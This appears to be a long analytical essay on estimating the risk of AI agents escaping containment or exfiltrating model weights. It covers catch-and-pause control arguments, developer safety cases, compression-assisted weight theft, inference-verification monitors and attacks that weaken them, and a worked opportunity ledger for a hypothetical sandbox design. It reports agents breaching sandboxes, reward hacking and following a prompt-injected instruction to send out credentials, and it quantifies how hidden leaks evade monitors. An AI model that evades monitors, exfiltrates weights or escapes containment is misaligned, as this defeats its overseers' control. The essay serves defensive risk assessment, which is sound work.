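The 1% figure assumes that one catch stops every system. If a catch ends only the run that made the attempt, the other runs continue with the same chance of success, and the risk over 10,000 attempts is back above 99.9%. OpenAI's August rule covers the "affected activity", so its protection depends on how broadly staff interpret that phrase. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that real responses will be less drastic than their example, and that a developer might withdraw only some systems or spend more on monitoring.

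Withdrawing all models after every catch is also impractical when catches are frequent. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which have caused no real-world harm. The companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. Reviewers have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones, and they may get it wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

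A developer also has to decide what counts as a catch. The blogger thezvi objects in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's proposed rules for escalating incidents don't cover an attempt that a safeguard prevented or that the model strategically abandoned. If only completed harm triggers a response, no failed attempt counts as a catch, and c in s/(s + c) is zero.

Some attempts are caught because the model reports them. Anthropic reports that every attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 to get around boundaries was minor and self-reported. Self-reports raise c for mistakes and overeager shortcuts, but they offer less protection if the model conceals its attempts, as a control argument has to assume.

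After a pause, the developer usually restarts its systems, and an attempt could again succeed before one is caught. If nothing has improved, each restart carries another 1% risk, and 70 rounds carry a 50% risk of at least one success. If the developer instead halves s after every catch, the total risk is about 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. A safety case therefore needs evidence that repairs work against the next attempt as well as the last one. OpenAI's repairs before the July attack did not prevent it. When OpenAI paused training again in September, a spokesperson said the company did not expect that pause to be its last.

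### How developers argue the point

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

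Much of the proposal concerns who can stop a run and when. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the main rules. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately if a discovery, such as a previously unknown security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

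That last rule is close to the response Clymer and colleagues assume, because it applies beyond the run in which the problem appeared. The rule about unacknowledged alerts is weaker. By itself, it would not have stopped the 20 September run, because someone acknowledged that alert within three minutes.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers all of these stages, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" for public release.

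Anthropic publishes risk reports on models it already uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out the argument about sabotage as a series of numbered claims. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, divides the risk much as Clymer and colleagues do. Harm requires the model to attempt a harmful action and the attempt to succeed despite monitoring and security, so Anthropic assesses the two separately. It applies the result to six routes to harm, including self-exfiltration, and rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August report raised the rating for misalignment to "low". According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report models misalignment more formally than the other risks it covers.

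The April update acknowledges that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions it considers, but its account of how the model is used doesn't say how many such opportunities there are. It describes the model as "used heavily" and "widely deployed" within the company. Anthropic also wrote of heavy use in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its August post says that cyber evaluations run "many thousands of times". The detailed accounts of OpenAI's guidelines by 卜 and The Indian Express mention no requirement to estimate the number of opportunities. Anthropic's exact count of 141,006 evaluation runs doesn't show how many of them gave the model an opportunity.

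Anthropic's update also cites heavy use as reassurance. It argues that earlier models couldn't reliably hide misaligned goals over a large volume of work, so the company would have expected to see warning signs. This is the race argument without numbers. If monitors notice each misaligned act with an independent probability of 1%, for example, 500 acts give a 99.3% chance of at least one warning. The reasoning works for a model that misbehaves often and in minor ways. Anthropic describes an exception, a model that decides it can't risk being caught and so does nothing, or acts only in ways likely to go unnoticed for months. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, and gives the argument from past experience less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger.

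A developer that relies on catching attempts can leave the total number of opportunities out of its safety case, provided that catching an attempt stops the deployment. It still has to state how many attempts could finish before the shutdown takes effect, which requires an attempt rate and a tested shutdown time.

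## Stolen weights and hidden messages: one success or many small ones

Most of the calculations so far concern harms that need a single success, such as leaking a password or getting a short instruction to another AI system. The risk of these harms depends on the number of attempts. Stealing the weights of a large model takes many partial successes, because the file is huge and each leak carries only a small piece of it, so the risk depends on how many bytes get out. If the theft needs months, a shutdown that takes an hour can still stop it, though that is too slow to stop a message that takes a second.

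Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and each leaks 1 kilobyte a day, about a third of a page of text, for a total of 30 megabytes a day. At that rate, leaking one terabyte (a million megabytes) of model weights would take about 33,000 days, or 91 years, while a 1-kilobyte message would get out with the first leak.

Even a weak monitor is useful against a theft this slow. If the developer has a 0.1% chance each day of discovering the leaks, a message that takes one day goes unnoticed 99.9% of the time. The chance that the weight theft goes unnoticed for 91 years is 0.999^33,333, which is practically zero. This assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of the other days, but a monitor that can't recognize the method may miss it every day.

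All of these figures are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Change to the example | Data to move | Data leaked per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 30 MB | 91 years |
| The thief compresses the weights 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 30 MB | 5.7 years |
| The target is a small model | 10 GB | 30 MB | 11 months |
| Each agent can leak 1 MB a day | 1 TB | 30 GB | 33 days |
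| 16-fold compression and 1 MB per agent | 62.5 GB | 30 GB | 2 days |
| The target is a short message | 1 kB | 30 MB | One leak |

### How compression and larger outputs speed up a theft

Companies compress models to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress them much further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that the thief doesn't need the compressed file to work straight away. Some additional training can repair the damage later, and it costs far less than training the model from scratch.

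Brown and colleagues compressed the small model Qwen2-1.5B about 14-fold, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after roughly 10-fold compression, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test how well the model still worked.

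Their formula for the length of a theft in days is

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the weights, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of what they receive. The table gives the resulting times.

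| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1% chance of discovery per day, a text-only theft of the full weights succeeds about one time in 400 without compression and 83% of the time with it.

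The times for voice and video are the least reliable because the formula uses the same daily chance of discovery however much data leaves. A thief who moved terabytes within hours would probably be easier to notice, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Still, the comparison shows that adding video to a text service may weaken its protection against weight theft far more than better compression would. Training a model to resist compression offers little help. When Brown and colleagues tried it, the weights became only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

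### Capping the total

Because weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. The limit has to apply to the total, because intruders can get around a limit on each transfer by splitting stolen files into smaller parts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists many intruders who have split files, including a group that did so to get around a 5-megabyte limit.

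Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers capping total output over a model's lifetime. The cap would hold even if attackers controlled every server behind it, as long as the equipment that counts the data stayed secure. It also doesn't depend on recognizing which data is stolen.

Whether this is practical depends on how much text the model has to send to users. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. By a common rule of thumb, its developer trains it on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens. Suppose it later generates the same number for users. Redwood Research hopes to compress this text to 0.1 bits per token by having a weaker model outside the data centre predict it, so that the servers send only corrections. The lifetime output would then fit into 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of the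 weights. But if a thief can compress the weights 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes, they would fit under a 250-gigabyte cap, so a safe cap has to be smaller than the compressed weights.

The post's author, who claims no expertise in security, gives a 25% chance that the proposal could cheaply stop any theft that doesn't breach the data centre's physical security. The author gives a 60% chance that upload limits are at least a useful line of defence, partly because a thief could hardly use the whole allowance without real users noticing that their answers had become strange or stopped arriving.

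Later work makes low caps look more feasible for text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model rewrite them more concisely before compression. With this method, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day could operate under a daily cap of about 30 gigabytes. A thief who somehow used the entire cap would need 33 days to steal a terabyte of weights, or two days if the weights were first compressed 16-fold.

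In May 2025, Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among its security measures for model weights. In a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company wrote that it expected its limits to become low enough to make theft very difficult even on badly compromised systems, but it did not claim that they already were.

### Checking replies against a trusted copy

A developer can also reduce the share of permitted output that a thief can use. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in normal-looking replies to an outside user, who is an accomplice.

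The defence relies on the seed, a starting number that determines a model's random choices. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should choose almost exactly the same tokens, differing only where small rounding differences change a choice. The developer logs every reply and reruns a random sample on a trusted server. Replies that carry hidden data will differ from the rerun more than rounding can explain.

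Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 500 prompts. At each position in a reply, they counted how many different tokens would still pass the check, which gives an upper limit on the information an attacker could hide. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. Stealing a terabyte of weights from a server that sends a terabyte a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one.

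That estimate is for uncompressed weights. If the thief compressed them 16-fold, the theft would take about 12 days instead of 200. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can also cut the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold, which would shorten the theft to about six days.

The paper gives two different false alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. Both are per token. If errors are independent, an honest reply of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at 0.01%.

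The protection also assumes that the checking server is honest, that the logs are complete and safe from tampering, that the attacker can't predict which replies the developer will check, and that there is no other route out of the data centre. Most importantly for agents, the method doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the model's own answer contains a secret, an honest rerun will produce the same answer and the check will pass. The method can therefore expose an agent that has taken over the server and altered the replies, but not one that leaks secrets in the answers it generates.

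Slow leaks are harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many replies while keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee requires the prompts and server software to stay similar to those used for calibration. When they set the earlier check to sound an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence across tokens, so the check might do better with a different rule.

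The new method caught an attacker who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. On two of the four models, an attacker who knew the seed almost always went undetected for all 250 replies. The fastest leak that the method never caught carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. But 250 replies of about 280 tokens, roughly the average length in the data, would carry some 2,100 bits, which is more than enough for a strong 256-bit encryption key.

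Weight theft can take only one success if an encryption key leaks. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly protected storage service. The attacker then needs only the key from the main servers, and no realistic data cap would stop it from leaking.

### Reading a low rate per message

Recent tests suggest that models can already get small secrets past network restrictions, at least with hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three such tasks in Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*. A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if it can send the same message repeatedly.

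If only one leak in 1,000 from the 30,000 agents reaches the receiver intact, stealing the weights takes 91,000 years instead of 91. But if every agent instead sends the same 1-kilobyte message once a day, 30 copies get through on the first day on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none gets through that day is about one in 11 trillion.

Failed copies don't hurt the sender if the receiver can recognize and discard them. This is easy with a password, because the receiver can try each version and keep the one that works. It may be impossible with a yes-or-no signal, and a receiver who gets one true answer among 999 random ones then learns almost nothing.

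A reviewer should therefore check how a test of hidden messages defines success. If the receiver can discard failures, the test should use pass@k, because pass^k requires every message to arrive and so understates the risk. The receiver could be another AI agent, as in the Hugging Face attack, so the test should count messages between agents as well as those that leave the company.

Repetition is risky for the sender if the monitor can detect failed messages, because the sender may be caught before any message succeeds. If failed messages look like ordinary text, the monitor may have almost no chance of catching them, in which case repetition adds almost no risk.

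Random checks can catch a long theft of weights, which takes many messages, but would probably miss a password sent in a single message. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages carry stolen data, a developer who checks 460 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If one message in a million carries a password, the same 460 checks have only a 0.05% chance of including it. To prevent that leak, the developer would have to check every message before it leaves or keep the password out of the agent's reach.

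## A worked review of a containment design

A company has to estimate how many harmful escapes its deployment would produce before it can choose between these protections. A hypothetical company plans to run 10,000 agents for 90 days and wants the risk of any harmful escape in that time to be below 1%. Its reviewer labels each input to the estimate "measured" if it comes from the company's own systems, "borrowed" if it comes from tests of something else, and "guessed" if it rests on judgement.

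### The layers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes realistic layers of containment. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a hardened container whose files last only for the session. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's own computer, runs code in a virtual machine. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives only a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a program that allows connections only to approved addresses.

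The invented company combines these measures. Each agent works in a container inside a virtual machine with a proxy, and a monitor can revoke the agent's token and end its session. A harmful escape then requires four things: the container has an opening, the agent uses it, the agent gets past the virtual machine or its proxy, and nothing stops the agent before it does damage.

Data can escape without a software bug, even when the isolation works as designed. Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside report showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available at it. Its standard components held up and its custom proxy failed, so a reviewer should trust custom-built parts less.

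TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of a software vendor, describes a public scheme for scoring the strength of seven sandbox layers from 0 to 4. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. The scores don't convert into probabilities, but a reviewer can use them to exclude layers that score 0 or 1 before estimating how often the others fail.

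### The opportunity ledger

An opportunity ledger starts with all the sessions in a deployment and works down to the harmful escapes. Each row multiplies the total from the row above.

| Input | Value | Label | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents × sessions a day × days | 10,000 × 20 × 90 | Measured | 18 million sessions |
| Sessions with an opening the agent can reach | 1 in 10,000 | Guessed | 1,800 opportunities |
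| The agent uses the opening | 1% | Borrowed | 18 attempts |
| The attempt gets past the next layer | 5% | Guessed | 0.9 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | Borrowed | 0.18 harmful escapes |

Each opportunity has a chance of 1% × 5% × 20%, or 1 in 10,000, of ending in a harmful escape. The deployment risk is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,800 ≈ 16%,

which is 16 times the company's limit.

The number of sessions comes from the company's logs of a similar service. The rate of openings is the weakest input, because nobody has published how often ordinary sessions contain one. Even a developer that searches its own records can undercount, as Anthropic did with its evaluation runs in July.

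The 1% comes from Siren, in which recent Claude models misused what they found in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios. According to the Chinese news site DoNews, Siren's sandboxes include Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, so the reviewer could ask for the latest rates in sandboxes like the company's own.

The 20% is rounded up from Anthropic's report that auto mode, the command check in Claude Code, misses about 17% of overeager actions. On the recorded Siren cases, the same check missed at most 4%, which would put the deployment risk at 3.5% or less. The estimated risk therefore changes more than fourfold depending on which test is used. Both risk estimates also assume that an alert leads to action. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the improvised message board in late May and did nothing.

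A single break-in rate borrowed from tests of hacking skill is a poor substitute for the ledger, because an office agent's sessions have little in common with those tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) names Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench among them. The tests produced six break-ins in 141,006 runs, and applying that rate to 18 million sessions would predict 766 break-ins instead of the ledger's 0.18.

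Monitoring figures are closer to ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single responses from the model). The ledger's 18 attempts in 18 million sessions are a similar rate, 0.0001%, but per session rather than per completion. If each session contained 50 completions, the published rate would allow up to 1,800 transfers in the same number of sessions. The published figure is also an upper limit, and it leaves out any transfers the monitor missed.

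Openings that come with a harmful instruction need their own row. In a phishing test at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a prompt that told Claude to read a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. If 1% of the 1,800 openings came with an instruction like this, the expected number of attempts would rise from 18 to 35, and the risk would rise to 30%.

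Agents with different powers also belong in separate rows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a register that records how many steps each agent takes between human checkpoints, how far its actions can be reversed, and how much it can reach if it fails. More steps between checkpoints raise the chance of a harmful action. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review therefore needs stronger containment than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

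### Turning benchmark results into step probabilities

No published test measures how often the company's model would get past this virtual machine and proxy, so the 5% has to come from judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) shows how experts can base such judgements on benchmark results. The organization SaferAI developed the method, mainly to model the risk of cyberattacks by people who use AI.

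The method breaks an attack into steps and matches each step with a relevant benchmark. Experts then consider a model whose hardest reliably solved task, meaning one it solves more than nine times in ten, is a particular task from that benchmark. They estimate how likely the step is to succeed with that model's help. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the step's probability of success.

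The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. When an attack needs several steps, the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. When either of two routes would be enough, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If the experts give a 2% chance of breaking out of the virtual machine and a 3% chance of getting through the proxy, the combined chance is 4.9%, close to the 5% in the ledger.

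To test the process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities that they sent to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one expert and doesn't show that the unaltered probabilities were right. The method is also slow. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using language models as estimators. When a language model worked from two different benchmarks of similar skills, its estimates of AI's effect stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is evidence that the estimates are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

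SandboxEscapeBench is a poor choice for the 5%, even though it has five levels of difficulty. The method assumes that a model which solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, but Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4. Murray and colleagues also avoid benchmarks on which the best models score near the maximum, and Mythos Preview had already escaped from all 18 containers at least once.

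The 5% also does not apply to a badly configured layer. AISI reports that frontier models can reliably exploit excessive privileges, unpatched runtimes and exposed Docker sockets. An exposed Docker socket lets a program in a container control the software that manages the container. If the company's second layer had a fault that let every attempt through, the expected number of harmful escapes would be 3.6 and the risk would be 97%.

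### How much each input matters

Doubling any one input doubles the expected number of harmful escapes, but the inputs differ in how far off they could be. The table gives the reviewer's range for each uncertain input, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. It also gives the risks that result from changing that input alone.

| Input | Low value | Risk | High value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
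| Sessions with an opening | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| Agent uses the opening | 0.33% | 6% | 3% | 42% |
| Attempt gets past the next layer | 1% | 3.5% | 25% | 59% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 7% | 6% | 60% | 42% |

All four inputs could be wrong at once. If the errors are independent, and each input is as likely to be too high as too low by a given factor, the 90% range for the expected number runs from 0.18/25 to 0.18 × 25, which puts the deployment risk between 0.7% and 99%. The average risk is about 30%, nearly twice the 16% from the best guesses, because correcting a tenfold underestimate raises the risk far more than correcting a tenfold overestimate lowers it. The true risk has only about a 7% chance of being below the 1% limit.

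The rate of openings accounts for half of this spread, so it is the first thing to measure. The company could take a random sample of sessions and check each one with a scanner or a model told to look for exits. If the guess is right, 100,000 sessions would contain about ten openings, enough to place the true rate between roughly 5 and 18 per 100,000. This alone would narrow the range for the expected number from a factor of 25 either way to a factor of ten.

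A published simulation shows how the choice of equations can determine such results. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models a chain of five events based on the Hugging Face attack: an agent cheats on its task, escapes, gains usable access, keeps it, and avoids detection. All five happened in 2.5% of simulated runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone, and 0.3% with every control strengthened. In 300 repeats with each coefficient changed at random by up to 25%, weak controls always did worst and strengthening every control always did best.

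Ozer and colleagues warn that the percentages hold only within their model. Monitoring's advantage over isolation also depends heavily on their equations. In those equations, going from no isolation to perfect isolation divides the odds of an escape by only about four, whereas monitoring affects two of the five events. Changing the coefficients by 25% can't show what would happen if isolation closed a route completely. The company can copy the model's structure, but it shouldn't use these results to choose monitoring over isolation.

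### One opening shared by many sessions

The 16% treats the 1,800 openings as unrelated, but many agents may use the same one, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

If all 1,800 openings are one flaw that leads to the same second layer, that layer may stop every attempt or none. It has a 5% chance of failing, in which case all 18 expected attempts get through and about 3.6 become harmful escapes. The monitor may also detect the method every time or never.

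| What the 1,800 openings share | Risk of any harmful escape | Average number if any occur | Expected number overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| The second layer | 4.9% | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| The second layer and the monitor's blind spot | 1% | 18 | 0.18 |

With everything shared, the design just about meets the company's 1% limit, but a failure would release 18 agents rather than one. A company that limits the chance of any escape therefore also needs to limit how many agents could escape at once.

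Sharing also changes what the guess of 1 in 10,000 means. If every session starts from the same software image, either all 18 million sessions have a given flaw in that image or none do. The reviewer then has to estimate the chance that the image is flawed, which could be far higher than 1 in 10,000. If it were 10%, and the later steps stayed independent between sessions, the risk of at least one harmful escape would be about 10%, and the expected number of harmful escapes would be 180.

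### Evidence for a 1% risk

The company would need about 540,000 runs to test the whole chain instead of estimating each step. To keep the risk over 1,800 separate openings at 1%, the chance of a harmful escape per opening must be no more than about 1 in 180,000. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about three times 180,000 runs, all containing an opening and none ending in a harmful escape. Only one in 10,000 ordinary sessions has an opening, so a test that used ordinary sessions would need about 5.4 billion of them.

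Many early SandboxEscapeBench tests cost about a dollar a run. At that price, 540,000 runs would cost about $540,000, which a large company could afford. But the present design would fail the test. If the ledger is right, it would produce about 54 harmful escapes in those runs. Even a design exactly at the limit would produce three on average. For a 90% chance of no harmful escapes, a design's true rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

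Tests of single steps are more useful at this stage because they can replace guesses with measurements. If 5 of 100 attempts on the second layer succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 1.6% to 11%. That is narrower than the experts' range of 1% to 25%, but it can replace that range only if the test starts from states an agent would actually reach.

### What the reviewer can ask for

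Every rate in the ledger needs a definition of what counts as one attempt. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents. The reports describe single runs, while the evaluations give rates at a fixed limit on steps, so readers can rarely compare them. The paper sets a minimum reporting standard that requires the information both often omit.

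The deployment risk depends on whether the 5% chance of getting past the second layer is per try or per session. If it is per try, and an agent can make ten tries in a session, the chance per session is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and the deployment risk is 76% instead of 16%. The reviewer should ask how many tries a session allows and whether a crashed session restarts automatically.

The ledger also shows which pass@k to request. With 18 expected attempts on the second layer, the relevant figure is about pass@18, which is 60% if each attempt has a 5% chance. If every attempt allows ten tries, it is pass@180. These figures are hard to predict from single-attempt results. Anthropic reports that attacks through hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

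If agents can share what they learn, the tests also need to include groups of agents. Suppose the first attempt to get past the second layer raises the success rate of later attempts from 5% to 50%. The expected number of successes then rises from 0.9 to 3.6.

The company can also change the design. The next table shows how some possible changes would affect the original ledger. The sizes of the improvements are assumed.

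| Change | Expected harmful escapes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 16% |
| Half as many agents | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| Faster revocation: 5% not stopped in time, instead of 20% | 0.045 | 4.4% |
| Stronger isolation: 1% get past the next layer, instead of 5% | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| Regular patching and checks: a tenth as many openings | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| A tenth as many openings and faster revocation | 0.0045 | 0.4% |

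No single change in the table is enough, and some changes can undermine others. Anthropic found that Cowork's virtual machine also kept out its customers' security software, so the software could no longer monitor the agent. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If stronger isolation cut the 5% to 1% but left nobody able to stop an agent in time, the product of the two steps would still be 1%.

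Logs that arrive after an escape shouldn't count towards stopping it. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies this rule to payments, where an audit after the money has gone doesn't count as containment. The paper counts any money the audit recovers separately, as a reduction in the loss.

Revoking one agent's token stops one session, but the company could pause all its agents whenever the monitor catches an attempt, even one that the second layer blocks. If the monitor catches 80% of attempts, the chance that a harmful escape comes before the first catch is only about 1.2%, by the formula s/(s + c). But with 18 attempts expected in 90 days, the company would have to pause about every six days. If it fixed nothing before restarting, the repeated 1.2% risks would add up to the original 16%, so the pauses help only if staff use them to find and close the opening.

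### The objection of false precision

A sceptic could say that the 16% figure makes guesses look like measurements. Two of the five inputs are guesses, and two come from tests of other systems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the steps are largely independent, probably underestimates extreme outcomes and depends on experts who may be biased. They also cite other researchers' proposal to replace exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude.

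The objection is right about the second digit, and a reviewer shouldn't report 16% without its range of 0.7% to 99%. Even with a range that wide, the reviewer can make a decision, because the design has only a 7% chance of meeting the limit. Writing "unlikely" instead would leave out the range and the reasons for it. Two reviewers who disagree can compare their ledgers and find, for example, that they differ only on the rate of openings, which the company can measure.

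Murray and colleagues also count it as an advantage that numbers can turn out to be wrong. The ledger predicts 18 attempts in 90 days, or about six in the first month. If that rate were right, the chance of no attempts in the first month would be about 0.25%, so the reviewer would have to lower an estimate if a reliable monitor recorded none. But it is hard to know whether the monitor is reliable. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A month without alerts might therefore mean only that the monitor missed the attempts.

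Better estimates can't account for a route that is missing from the ledger. Murray and colleagues leave out the term that normally allows for such routes, to keep their first version simple. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an overlooked route that makes a harmful escape almost certain. The total risk is then 25% for the original design, and at least 10% however much the company improves the layers in its ledger. A reviewer who suspects that routes are missing should have testers, including capable models, look for them. Aviation regulators can demand less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours partly because aircraft have long operating records, and agents have no comparable history.

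### The decision and when to repeat it

Given these figures, the reviewer should refuse the full deployment and could offer a pilot of 100 agents for 60 days. The pilot's risk is about 0.12% at the ledger's rates and about 0.7% when averaged over the reviewer's uncertainty, both under the limit. Its 120,000 sessions should contain about 12 openings, which would give the company a first measurement of its least certain input. The reviewer should require that every session be checked for openings and should group openings by cause, since 12 openings from the same flaw would reveal little about how often new flaws appear.

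Each new model needs a new ledger, even if the sandbox stays the same. An opening counts only if the model can find it, so a more capable model can have more opportunities in the same software. Kaviani, cited by Infobae, expects models to keep getting better at finding unknown flaws. The other inputs can also rise or fall. Using Mythos 5's misuse rate of 25.8% instead of 1% gives a risk of 99%. After its own incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and began using unreleased models to test its virtualization software. The company can do the same with each new model before deploying it.

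New tools also add openings, and an approved tool can change. Anthropic notes that a tool on someone else's server may behave differently at any time after approval, whereas a company can keep a tool it installs itself at a fixed version. Approval for a remote tool should therefore have an expiry date. Adding memory that lasts between sessions also calls for a new review, because a malicious instruction stored there loads every time the agent starts.

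Growth can make a control inadequate without any change to the agent. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* calculates the share of harmful events that a control must stop as

1 − (acceptable loss) / (expected loss without the control),

or zero if the expected loss is already acceptable. In its payment example, the pilot needs no containment, but the proposed volume needs about 75%, and checking a sample of cases achieves only about 31%.

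The same calculation works for the agents if we replace losses with expected escapes and set the acceptable number at 0.01. With 100 agents over 90 days, the expected number of attempts that get past the second layer is 0.009, so the design meets the limit even if the monitor stops none of them. With 10,000 agents the number is 0.9, and the monitor would have to stop 98.9% of them in time. It stops only 80%, so the design does not meet the limit.
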